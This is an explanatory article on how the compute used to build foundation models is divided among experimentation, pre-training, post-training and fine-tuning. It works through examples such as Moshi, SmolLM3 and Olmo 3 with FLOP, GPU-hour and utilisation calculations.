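# Experimentation, pre-training, post-training and fine-tuning: how each phase of building a foundation model uses compute

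## The four phases and how their compute is counted

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data, such as text from the web, so that people can later adapt it to many tasks. Current models have billions of *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. Language models, the best-known kind of foundation model, process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the model predicts tokens, and the software measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. This arithmetic runs on graphics processors (GPUs), often thousands at once.

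Developers of foundation models try out designs, train the chosen one on a very large corpus, teach the resulting model to answer in a useful form, and sometimes adapt it further to a particular task. This work ranges from hundreds of short jobs on a few GPUs to a single job that occupies a cluster for weeks. Most published figures cover only the training that led directly to the released model. To tell how much compute it took to build a model, a reader has to know which phases a figure covers and what unit it uses.

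### Four phases

Moshi is a model for spoken conversation from the open-science lab Kyutai. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the runs in Moshi's training logs into four phases. A *run* is one training job with one fixed configuration, from its launch until it ends or someone cancels it.

*Experimentation* is the exploratory phase, in which researchers test alternative architectures and ways for the model to operate before anything is final. It takes many runs, typically of moderate size, and its definition doesn't specify a particular kind of data.

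*Pre-training* starts once the team has settled the general pipeline and the type of architecture. The model learns from a large general corpus, which for Moshi was seven million hours of audio, most of it containing English speech. Pre-training involves fewer runs than experimentation, but each uses far more compute. For Moshi's main model, only pre-training had runs above five GPU-years (a GPU-year is one GPU occupied for 8,760 hours).

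*Post-training* refines the model's parameters on suitable datasets so that it can handle particular input and output formats. Moshi, for example, learned when to speak and when to listen from dialogues with a separate audio track for each speaker. Post-training runs are mid-sized compared with those of the other phases, and most of the compute went into runs of less than a GPU-year.

*Fine-tuning* adapts the model to one application with a smaller, specialised dataset. Kyutai used 20,000 hours of synthetic instruction data to make Moshi behave like a useful assistant, and no fine-tuning run of the main model took more than a GPU-month.

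Each phase in this scheme includes the tuning runs as well as the run that produced the released parameters, so "pre-training compute" covers more than one big run. López-Rauhut and colleagues put failed runs in a separate category, so a pre-training run ruined by a bug adds nothing to the pre-training total. They applied the four phases only to the novel parts of Moshi. They used the single label "train" for the underlying text model and the component that turns sound into tokens, which are both fairly standard.

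### The same work under other names

Kyutai's instruction data went into fine-tuning, a step most language-model developers would call post-training. *The Five Camps of Language Model Development* (Raffel, 2025) describes post-training as turning a raw base model into something that can respond to queries, use tools and carry out tasks. The methods are fine-tuning on demonstrations, learning from preferences, and reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. In this usage, fine-tuning is one post-training technique, usually called *supervised fine-tuning*.

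*Towards Decentralized and Sustainable Foundation Model Training with the Edge* (Xue, Madhyastha and colleagues, 2025) divides development into only two phases, pre-training and fine-tuning. It counts chat training as fine-tuning, along with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which it also calls a post-training process. This inconsistent terminology also affects databases. The research group Epoch AI has a separate column for fine-tuning compute in its database of models. According to *Estimation*, the group's guide to filling in the database, one criterion for the column is whether a model's authors described the training as fine-tuning.

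*Mid-training* is a shorter stage on selected data after the main pre-training run, often followed by a further stage on long texts. It shares features with both pre-training and post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, places both stages inside base-model training, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, then 100 billion of mid-training, then 50 or 100 billion of long texts. Yet the developers chose the data for the later stages to strengthen mathematics, code, reasoning and instruction following, which post-training depends on. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives mid-training its own chapter between pre-training and post-training, and both the mid-training and post-training chapters cover software engineering and terminal use.

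Where the line between phases is drawn can change a result a good deal. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the resources used to build Olmo 3. They count supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples as part of the "shared base", because both the reasoning variant and the instruction-following variant start from it. For the model with 32 billion parameters, that step took about 18,000 GPU-hours, while the instruction-following variant's own post-training took about 7,100. Counting the shared step as post-training would make that variant's post-training figure about three and a half times as large.

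| Training step | López-Rauhut and colleagues | *Olmo 3* and Raffel | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large general corpus | pre-training | pre-training | pre-training |
| Selected data, then long texts | no separate label | mid-training and long-context extension, inside base-model training | no separate label |
| Conversational format | post-training | post-training | fine-tuning |
| Instruction data | fine-tuning | post-training (supervised fine-tuning) | fine-tuning |
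| Preferences and reinforcement learning | no separate label | post-training | fine-tuning |
| One particular application | fine-tuning | no separate label | fine-tuning |

### Final runs and development

Compute in any phase can also be classified as final-run or development compute. A *final run* is a run whose parameters end up in the released model. Each phase normally has one, but some have more. The Olmo team, for example, trained the 32-billion-parameter model on its reasoning examples twice, at different learning rates, and merged the results, so both runs count as final. *Development compute* is all other compute, including small tests, sweeps over settings, debugging, failures, and *ablations*, which are runs that remove or change one element to measure its effect. Some development can happen after the final run. Kyutai, for instance, ran most of its ablations after the final model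 existed. The *development multiplier* is total compute divided by final-run compute, so a multiplier of 5 means that four fifths of the compute went into development.

### Units

The most abstract unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures speed, but papers often use "FLOPs" for both. Some papers count in petaflop-days of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. In *Green AI*, Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recommended operation counts as the standard measure because anyone can derive them from a model's design and they do not depend on the hardware. They conceded that the count leaves out memory use, and that two implementations of the same model may do very different amounts of work. The count also leaves out numerical precision. Epoch AI does not adjust for it, although an A100 GPU's peak speed is twice as high in 16-bit arithmetic as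 in its fast 32-bit mode.

GPU-hours are easier to get, since a cluster's logs record them. Eight GPUs running for ten hours make 80 GPU-hours, whether or not they are busy. The unit works well within one cluster of identical machines, which is what Kyutai had, but poorly for comparing different chips. For that reason, Morrison, Smith and Strubell counted 4.9 million hours on AMD processors separately from their NVIDIA hours. GPU-hours also don't distinguish idle time from work. During reinforcement learning of the larger instruction-following Olmo 3 model, the GPUs that generated answers and the GPUs that updated the parameters each logged 2,853 GPU-hours, but the first group used 4.7 times as much energy because the second spent much of its time waiting for answers.

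Measured energy use captures that difference. López-Rauhut and colleagues had no power readings, so they multiplied GPU-time by a constant share of the chips' rated power, which makes their breakdown of energy by phase identical to their breakdown of GPU-time. Energy figures also depend on which equipment is included. Morrison, Smith and Strubell multiply GPU power by 1.74 to account for the rest of the server equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and other building overheads, which slightly more than doubles it. Carbon emissions also depend on the local power grid, and Schwartz and colleagues rejected them as a yardstick because researchers in different places could not compare their results.

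The same run can have different cost estimates depending on how its compute is priced. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) multiplies chip-hours by the depreciated cost of the hardware, adds 23% for networking, and adds the cost of energy. It compares the result with a simpler estimate that prices the same compute at historical cloud rental rates.

### Six operations per parameter per token

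Operation counts are worth using because they follow from a simple rule: training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) was an early source for this rule. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, derives it from a single matrix. The matrix has P rows and M columns, so it has PM parameters, and T tokens pass through it, each as a list of P numbers.

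1. In the forward pass the GPU multiplies the tokens by the matrix. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. That makes 2 × T × PM FLOP.
2. In the backward pass the GPU works out how the error depends on each parameter. This is another matrix product of the same size, so again 2 × T × PM.
3. It also works out how the error depends on the matrix's inputs, because the layer before needs this for its own correction. That is a third product of the same size.

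The sum is 6 × T × PM, with 2 from the forward pass and 4 from the backward pass. Added up over all the matrices in the network, this gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Generating text needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2 × parameters × tokens FLOP. The factors of 2 and 6 also apply in every later phase. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the factor of 6 for supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, it counts one forward pass to generate the answers, one for a reference model that evaluates them, and a normal training pass. If the reference model is the same size as the model being trained, the total is 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 FLOP per parameter for each answer token.

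The rule leaves out attention, the operation that relates each token to the others in the text. Attention uses more compute per token as the text gets longer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, ignored it because it typically made up less than 10% of the total compute for the models it covered. In a typical network, attention increases the rule's estimate by a fraction equal to the text length divided by eight times the network's width (the number of values that represent one token). At a width of 8,192, the increase is 6% for texts of 4,096 tokens and 100% for texts of about 65,000. The rule therefore suits ordinary pre-training but can greatly underestimate the compute used in long-text training.

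In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains many parallel blocks, and each token passes through only a few of them. The formula should therefore count only the *active* parameters, which are those a given token uses. Reflection AI's Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and its pre-training covered 23.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while counting all of them would give 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twenty times too much.

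Energy measurements support the correction. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) compared an ordinary model of one billion parameters with a mixture-of-experts model that had one billion active parameters out of seven billion. The ordinary model used 10 megawatt-hours per trillion tokens, and the mixture-of-experts model used just under 11. They attributed the small difference to routing tokens to the right blocks.

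### From operations to GPU-hours

No GPU runs at its rated peak for long, because it waits for memory and for other GPUs. *Utilisation* is the share of the peak that goes into the model's own arithmetic:

utilisation = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ peak FLOP per second

To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results in the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. The GPU then performs more than 6 FLOP per parameter per token, but the numerator excludes this extra work.

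Training a model with one billion parameters on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) lists the NVIDIA H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic as 989.4 trillion FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, one GPU does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run takes about 421 GPU-hours, or a little over two days on eight GPUs. At 20% utilisation, the same FLOP take 842 GPU-hours.

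Epoch AI puts typical utilisation in large distributed training at 30 to 50%. It prefers to count operations from the architecture and the data, because estimating compute from GPU-hours usually means guessing the utilisation.

The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring tools report differs from arithmetic utilisation because it measures the share of time in which the chip is running anything at all. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, recorded both in almost 3,000 small training runs on six kinds of GPU. When the GPU processed one example at a time, arithmetic utilisation was around 1%, while the NVIDIA tools showed 40 to 55%. With 128 examples at a time, arithmetic utilisation rose to 28 to 44%, and the tools showed nearly 90%. An AMD chip reported 100% GPU utilisation throughout.

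A figure in the Moshi study could lead to this mistake. López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate electricity use with a utilisation factor of 95%, based on what Kyutai's researchers observed. That is reasonable for estimating electricity, though perhaps a little high for early experiments. Using it in the conversion above would make Moshi's FLOP count two or three times too large, if arithmetic utilisation was in Epoch AI's usual range.

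### The number of experiments

All of this prices a single run. For the cost of a whole research result, Schwartz and colleagues proposed a formula with three factors:

cost of a result ∝ E × D × H

E is the compute needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of experiments with different settings. For a language model, E × D is the familiar 6 × parameters × tokens. Morrison, Na and colleagues adopted the formula E × D × H in 2025 and noted that developers usually report E × D but not H.

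Schwartz and colleagues called the formula a simplification because different settings can change the compute per example and because it ignores repeated passes over the data. A bigger problem is that experiments are rarely as large as the final run. Morrison, Na and colleagues counted 375 development runs for their models with seven billion parameters, which used 196 megawatt-hours in total, or about half a megawatt-hour each. The final training of one such model, OLMo 2 7B, used 157 megawatt-hours. Multiplying that figure by 375 would give about 300 times the energy that development actually used. A usable estimate has to add up the runs individually, or at least multiply the number of runs in each phase by their typical size and add the results.

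Even when a study adds up its development compute, the percentage it reports needs a stated denominator. Morrison, Na and colleagues reported in 2025 that development came to about 50% of training, and their tables show 459 megawatt-hours for development against 913 for the fully trained models. That makes development a third of the total, with a multiplier of 1.5, which is how López-Rauhut and colleagues read the study. A year later, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, by Morrison and colleagues, cites the same result as about 50% of total compute, which would mean a multiplier of 2. The later paper also reports that development's share grew from about 50% to 82%, but the tables support the lower figure, so the starting share was probably about a third.

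## Exploratory experimentation: many runs at small and medium scale

Before a team commits a cluster to one long run, it has to choose an architecture, training settings and data, and reasoning alone often leads to poor choices. For example, Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) points out that scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though they seem like excellent training text, because they are highly specialised and use a narrow academic style. Developers therefore test their choices first, on small models or on short runs of the full-size model. The playbook explains how Hugging Face built SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion parameters trained on 11 trillion tokens, and reports how many GPU-hours the tests used.

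### Debugging

A debugging run tests whether training works at all with new code or a new cluster configuration. Simple programming mistakes use little compute because they show up quickly. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), a study of two clusters at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists 620 crashes from type errors. They came after 0.9 minutes on average and used about 1.6 GPU-hours each.

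Other faults appear only when hundreds of GPUs work together or after days of training. The Shanghai researchers found that debugging jobs requested widely varying numbers of GPUs, since developers have to test every type of task. The SmolLM3 team had to restart its main run after one trillion tokens because of an unexpected scaling problem. The restart and related debugging took 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth as many as the main run.

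### Architecture trials

In an architecture trial, the team starts from a *baseline*, a design that already works, and changes one part of it, such as the attention mechanism. If the change improves the results, or makes the model faster without making it noticeably worse, the team adds it to the baseline and tests the next change against the new version. If a change also alters the number of parameters, the team adjusts the network's width or depth to keep the comparison fair.

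In its standard trial, Hugging Face trained a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens. At 42,000 tokens per second on each GPU, this took about a day and a half on eight H100s, or 300 GPU-hours. SmolLM3's main run used about a thousand times as many.

The team also ran trials with the full three-billion-parameter model, but on 100 billion tokens instead of 11 trillion. At the main run's pace, each would take about 2,500 GPU-hours, more than eight times as many as the smaller trial. For very large models, full-size trials usually take too much compute. Kimi K2, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. Its developers ran some of their tests on a model with half a billion active parameters, which needs about a 64th of the compute per token.

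### Hyperparameter sweeps

*Hyperparameters* are settings that the developer chooses and training does not adjust, such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters) and the batch size (how many tokens each step processes). In a sweep, the developer trains the same design with different values and keeps those that work best.

Compute use rises quickly if the team tries every combination of hyperparameters. Four hyperparameters with five values each give 625 combinations. At 300 GPU-hours per run, testing them all would take 187,500 GPU-hours, about two thirds of the GPU-hours used for SmolLM3's main run. Varying one hyperparameter at a time takes only 17 runs, or about 5,100 GPU-hours, but can miss interactions between them. Hugging Face advises against exhaustive searches.

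Stopping weak runs early saves more compute. If a team starts ten runs, stops nine of them after a fifth of their length and finishes the best, it uses the compute of 2.8 full runs instead of ten. But the run that leads at that point might not finish best. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested this with a sweep in which changes to the code took effect only after the first fifth of training. Predicting that the run currently ahead would finish ahead gave the right order for 46% of the pairs of runs. Two language models, given a description of each change, ordered all 36 pairs correctly.

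Zhao and colleagues also had one of these models choose which run to continue in existing pre-training sweeps. Its choices ended very close to the best final loss and used 33.5% to 42.6% less training than a rule that kept the runs currently in the lead. But these were pilot studies, and none of the methods tested could reliably predict which runs would fail.

### Data-mixture tests

In a data-mixture test, the team fixes the architecture and varies the proportions of web text, code, mathematics and other sources to choose the mixture for the long training run. Each test takes about as much compute as an architecture trial of the same size, but the results are harder to judge because a lower loss (prediction error) does not necessarily mean a more capable model. For example, a model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on web pages because Wikipedia's next token is easier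 to predict.

Developers therefore compare mixtures on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. To save time, Hugging Face used only 1,000 questions from most of them. It ran its mathematics and programming benchmarks on the three-billion-parameter model but not the one-billion-parameter one. Testing whether more code in the mixture improves programming, for example, thus required the 2,500-hour trial instead of the 300-hour one.

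### Scaling-law ladders

The trials above compare options at one size. Developers also train a series of small models of different sizes, called a *scaling-law ladder*, to fit a *scaling law*, which is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, data or compute. They use the formula to predict how a much larger model will perform before they pay to train it.

1. The team fixes the architecture, the data mixture and the number of tokens per parameter.
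2. It trains several models of increasing size, the rungs of the ladder. Each run has to finish, because the formula relates final losses.
3. It fits a curve to the results. A common form is loss = floor + k × parameters^(−α), where the floor is the loss that no model of this kind can get below, and k and α describe how quickly larger models approach it.
4. It extends the curve to the size of the planned model and reads off the predicted loss.
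5. If the prediction is good enough, the team launches the large run. If it has built ladders for two recipes, it picks the one whose curve is lower at the target size.

Suppose the planned model has 10 billion parameters and will train on 2 trillion tokens, or 200 tokens per parameter. The losses in this example are invented.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of the target run | Final loss |
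|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rung 1 | 100 million | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 3.25 |
| Rung 2 | 200 million | 40 billion | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.04% | 3.00 |
| Rung 3 | 400 million | 80 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.16% | 2.80 |
| Rung 4 | 800 million | 160 billion | 7.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.64% | 2.64 |
| Whole ladder | | | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 0.85% | |
| Target | 10 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 100% | 2.28 (predicted) |

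Successive doublings in size lower the loss by 0.25, 0.20 and then 0.16. A curve with a floor of 2.0 fits all four points if the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by a fifth with each doubling, which makes α about 0.32. The target is 12.5 times as large as the largest run, or about 3.6 doublings, so the part above the floor should fall from 0.64 to 0.28, giving a predicted loss of 2.28.

On H100s at 40% utilisation, the whole ladder takes about 720 GPU-hours and the target run about 84,000. The ladder uses so little compute because compute grows with the square of the model's size when the number of tokens per parameter stays fixed. A model with 8% of the target's parameters needs 0.64% of its compute. For the same reason, the top rung uses three quarters of the ladder's compute, and a fifth rung of 1.6 billion parameters would raise the ladder's total from 0.85% to 3.4% of the target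 run's compute.

The extra rung may still be worth the compute, because small errors grow when a curve extends so far. If the top rung's loss had been 2.65 instead of 2.64, a curve through the three largest rungs would predict 2.36 for the target, so an error of 0.01 in one measurement would change the prediction by more than 0.07. Building a separate ladder for each option also multiplies the compute needed. Testing ten data mixtures would take 8.5% of the target run's compute with four rungs each, and 34% with five.

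### Ablations and the price of SmolLM3's tests

In an ablation, a team removes one element from a working recipe to see whether it is needed. Testing ten elements this way takes ten runs, plus one of the complete recipe. Researchers also use ablations to support the claims in a paper. For Moshi, these ablations and the safety analyses together took more compute than the final training runs.

Hugging Face uses "ablation" more broadly to mean any controlled comparison, including the architecture and data tests described above. It ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3.

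| Work on SmolLM3 | GPU-hours | Relative to the main run |
|---|---|---|
| Main pre-training run | 276,480 | 100% |
| Ablations for pre-training | 69,120 | 25% |
| Ablations for mid-training | 46,080 | 17% |
| Restart and debugging | 46,080 | 17% |
| Total | 437,760 | 158% |

The development multiplier is therefore about 1.6, and the average ablation took at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The playbook lists 15 days of pre-training ablations in its table but 20 in its text. With 20 days on the same 192 GPUs, development would use two thirds as many GPU-hours as the main run instead of 58%, and the multiplier would be 1.7. Neither multiplier includes post-training.

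These figures come from a project that could reuse a lot of earlier work. Hugging Face already had a recipe from SmolLM2, a smaller English-language model, and its architecture followed Meta's widely used Llama design. According to the playbook, a team without a proven recipe should expect ablations to be a substantial part of its budget.

### When small models mislead

In Hugging Face's experience, a team can confidently reject a change that hurts a small model, but if the change helps, the team still has to check that the benefit holds with more training and on a model closer to the final one.

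Some abilities are too weak to measure in a small model. Early in training, models often fail to pick the letter of the right option in a multiple-choice test, even when they have learned something about the subject. Hugging Face avoided this problem by comparing the probability the model assigned to each possible answer. That works for factual questions, but short experiments seldom produce a model that can write out a useful solution to a mathematics problem. A change that affects only this ability may therefore look worthless in a small trial.

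Size can also affect the result. The harm from training on scientific papers is greatest in small models, so a mixture that suits a one-billion-parameter proxy might not be best for a model a hundred times larger. Some problems depend on the length of the run or the number of GPUs, like the one that led to SmolLM3's restart despite more than 100 ablations.

Exploratory experiments are harder in a new modality, such as speech. The team has no proven baseline to change one part at a time, and no earlier scaling curves to show how large a trial must be. It may not even have a benchmark for the qualities it wants. Kyutai had to generate speech samples for people to judge, because a low prediction error doesn't guarantee a natural conversation. When a small trial fails, the idea may be bad or the model may be too small, and the only way to find out is to train a larger one.

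López-Rauhut and colleagues found that Moshi's text model, a fairly standard design, took about 6.5 times as much compute in total as its final training run. For the main speech model, the multiplier was around 40. They attribute the difference to novelty. The speech model's multiplier is also about 25 times SmolLM3's, which was 1.6. However, 40 is not a general rule for new modalities, because the comparison covers two parts of one project and the multipliers include all research, even work done after the design was settled.

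### The experiments behind the OLMo models

The Allen Institute for AI has published a breakdown of its development runs by model size. The 2025 study, by Morrison and colleagues, covers the institute's models up to OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3. The institute used these runs to stabilise training, compare ways of initialising the parameters, test mid-training recipes, and choose hyperparameters and data mixtures through scaling-law experiments.

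| Model group | Runs | GPU-hours | Energy (MWh) | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion parameters | 20 | 29,000 | 19 | 1,450 |
| 1 billion | 227 | 164,000 | 109 | 720 |
| 7 billion | 375 | 269,000 | 196 | 720 |
| 13 billion | 156 | 191,000 | 116 | 1,220 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 35 | 27,000 | 19 | 770 |
| Total | 813 | 680,000 | 459 | 840 |

The figures for the one-billion-parameter group are the totals minus the figures for the other groups. The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters account for 68% of the energy. Morrison and colleagues round this to about 70% and attribute it to the size of these models and to the team's own priorities.

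In the last column, a typical run with the seven-billion-parameter model took no more GPU-hours than one with a model a seventh of its size, so it must have processed far fewer tokens. The energy figures support this. If experiments used as much energy per token as the final runs, the average experiment covered about 48 billion tokens with the one-billion-parameter model and only 13 billion with the seven-billion-parameter model. The final OLMo 2 7B run covered 4 trillion tokens. The institute did much of its testing close to the final size, and limited the compute this took by keeping the runs short.

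The average of 840 GPU-hours is fairly close to Hugging Face's upper limit of 1,150 per ablation. Both teams worked on models of a few billion parameters, so the agreement may not hold for much larger projects. The OLMo table does not separate runs by purpose, so it doesn't show how much compute went to sweeps, ladders or failures.

### Counting jobs on a cluster

Cluster records list every job that developers submit, by type, including jobs too small to appear in a paper. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* uses six months of records from 2023, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory was developing language models of 7 billion to more than 123 billion parameters. The lab's two clusters, Seren and Kalos, had 4,704 A100 GPUs in total and processed about 684,000 GPU jobs, with a median duration of two minutes.

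On Kalos, evaluations, which test a saved version of a model on benchmarks, made up 92.9% of the jobs but used 0.8% of the GPU time. Pre-training made up 3.2% of the jobs and used 94.0% of the time. Seren also hosted supervised fine-tuning and smaller exploratory models that handle images or other media as well as text, and pre-training there made up 0.9% of the jobs and used 69.5% of the time.

Experiments on Kalos probably took more than 6% of the compute. The study has no separate category for architecture trials or sweeps, so its pre-training figure probably includes many of them along with the final runs. The number of jobs can also differ from the number of runs. When a long run crashes and the developers restart it, it appears in the records as two jobs. The job count depends on how a team organises its work, too. Kyutai evaluated its models periodically within each training run, so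 most of its evaluation did not add to the number of jobs.

The records also predate the large reinforcement-learning runs of recent reasoning models. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025), a study of slow machines that delay training jobs, has newer records, from January to May 2024, but it includes only pre-training jobs on at least 128 GPUs, which excludes most small experiments. Kyutai's logs are a closer successor because they cover 3,534 runs, small and large, on the new parts of Moshi.

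### Experiments run by AI agents

In all these projects, both compute and researchers' time limited the number of experiments. AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, now write and launch experiments themselves, so each additional run takes less staff time. Runs can also use more compute, however, because according to Zhao and colleagues, today's agents train every run to its end, while a researcher would watch the early results and stop the weak ones. In the ten-run sweep described above, an agent that finished every run would use more than three and a half times as much compute as the researcher.

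The best evidence on how much AI speeds up a leading developer's research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

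Faster progress does not necessarily mean more experiments. Agents could also help researchers choose better ones, or fix faults sooner. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that compute limits what additional ideas are worth, because researchers cannot tell which ideas work without testing them. The argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

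software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by AI. If agents double the effective labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The speed of progress doubles only if research compute doubles too. A company whose researchers become more productive therefore has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. When Tadepalli accounts for this growth in compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

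If agents launch twice as many experiments and research compute doesn't grow, the average experiment has to use half as much compute. That suits quick checks and early sweeps. It helps less with a new modality or a problem that appears only at scale, because more small trials would not answer questions that need a few large ones.

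## Pre-training: few runs that each use a great deal of compute

Once experiments have settled the design, developers train a full-size model on the whole corpus. Long runs take most of the compute, even in a project with thousands of short ones. In Moshi's logs, López-Rauhut and colleagues found that 13% of the runs accounted for nearly 89% of the compute. The larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, is a good worked example because its developers published the run's token count, GPU-hours and speed.

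### One training run, step by step

Pre-training minimises the *next-token loss*. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss depends only on the probability it gave to the token that did come next:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it)

The sum runs over all T tokens. A token that the model gave a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, while one that it gave 1% adds 4.6. The loss of 2.28 in the scaling-law example above corresponds to a typical probability of about 10%.

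The text itself contains the answers, so nobody has to label the data and a corpus can run to trillions of tokens. Song, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) that mid-training and supervised fine-tuning minimise the same loss on different data.

The Olmo team planned a single pass over a mixture of 5.93 trillion tokens, but stopped the 32-billion-parameter run at 5.5 trillion. Even in a single pass, the model trains on some documents several times, because the developers put extra copies of the better ones into the mixture.

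The software divides the pass into steps. For the 32-billion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs, each step works as follows:

1. The software takes 1,024 texts of 8,192 tokens each, about 8.4 million tokens in total, and gives one text to each GPU.
2. Each GPU runs the forward pass on its text and calculates the loss.
3. In the backward pass, it calculates the gradient, which indicates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss.
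4. The GPUs average their gradients over the network.
5. The optimiser, the part of the software that adjusts the parameters, uses the average to update the model.

By the end of the run, each GPU was processing 1,960 tokens per second, so a step took a little over four seconds. The run needed about 656,000 steps. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous one produced, so the team can't split the run into parallel jobs. Each step also can't finish until the slowest GPU has done its part.

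This run would have taken a single GPU 120 years, and one GPU does not have enough memory to train the model. At two bytes each, the 32 billion parameters take up 64 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, and training must also store gradients, optimiser state and intermediate results. The Olmo team therefore kept 16 copies of the model and spread each across 64 GPUs.

With this method, the GPUs collect the full parameters of each part of the network just before they need them, and discard them afterwards. Recomputing intermediate results saves additional memory but slows training. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found that recomputing every block of the network in a newer version of the Olmo training software cut peak memory by about a quarter and speed by about a fifth.

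### Checkpoints and restarts

The software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to resume the run. If one GPU fails, the whole run stops and then restarts from the last checkpoint.

The share of GPU-hours lost to failures rises quickly with the size of the cluster. Suppose each GPU fails once in five years. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs then has a failure about every 43 hours. If the software saves a checkpoint every two hours and a restart takes half an hour, each failure sets the whole cluster back about an hour and a half on average. That wastes about 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly the amount used by five of Hugging Face's standard architecture trials, but all the failures together waste only about 3% of the run's GPU-hours. With 16,384 GPUs, a failure would come every 2.7 hours, and the same settings would waste more than 40%. Larger clusters therefore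 need more frequent checkpoints and faster restarts.

Checkpoints also help when the hardware works but the training goes wrong. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes repeated *loss spikes*, sudden jumps in the prediction error, during the training of a Chinese model. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helped only until the spikes returned. The developers traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the routing of tokens seemed to make worse. They stabilised the run by suppressing these values and no longer updating the routing in step with the rest of the network.

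A team may also want to continue a run on a different number of GPUs. Olmo 3's larger model trained on 512 GPUs for about nine and a half days and then on 1,024 for another 35 days. Tao and colleagues' software makes such changes easier by saving checkpoints in a form that doesn't depend on how the model was split across GPUs.

### Why teams seldom repeat a full run

Repeating the run would take another million GPU-hours and occupy all 1,024 GPUs for about six weeks. At the $2 per H100-hour that *Olmo 3* assumes, it would cost $2.1 million. A team could use the same GPU-hours to run 3,500 of Hugging Face's standard trials and answer many more questions. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of seven billion parameters or fewer, then applied it to the larger one.

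With only one full run, developers can't measure how much of the result is due to chance, such as the order of the data. They also tend to adjust a run in progress instead of starting again. The Olmo team planned the smaller model's learning-rate schedule for 5 trillion tokens, then stretched its second half to extend the run to 5.93 trillion. The team ended the larger model's run early and accepted a final learning rate slightly higher than planned.

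### Calculating Olmo 3's utilisation

Morrison and colleagues list the larger model's pre-training as 6 trillion tokens and 1,050,287 H100-hours. With the rule of six operations per parameter per token, this gives:

training compute ≈ 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.15 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At their 16-bit peak of 989.4 trillion operations per second, the GPUs could have done this much in the same time:

1,050,287 × 3,600 × (989.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP

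Dividing the first figure by the second gives a utilisation of about 31%. Several approximations affect this result:

- **Tokens.** The run stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, not 6 trillion. That lowers the compute to 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the utilisation to 28%.
- **Attention.** The rule leaves it out. At the run's final speed, the rule gives a utilisation of 38%, while the developers report 41%, probably because they count attention. The same correction would raise 28% to about 30%.
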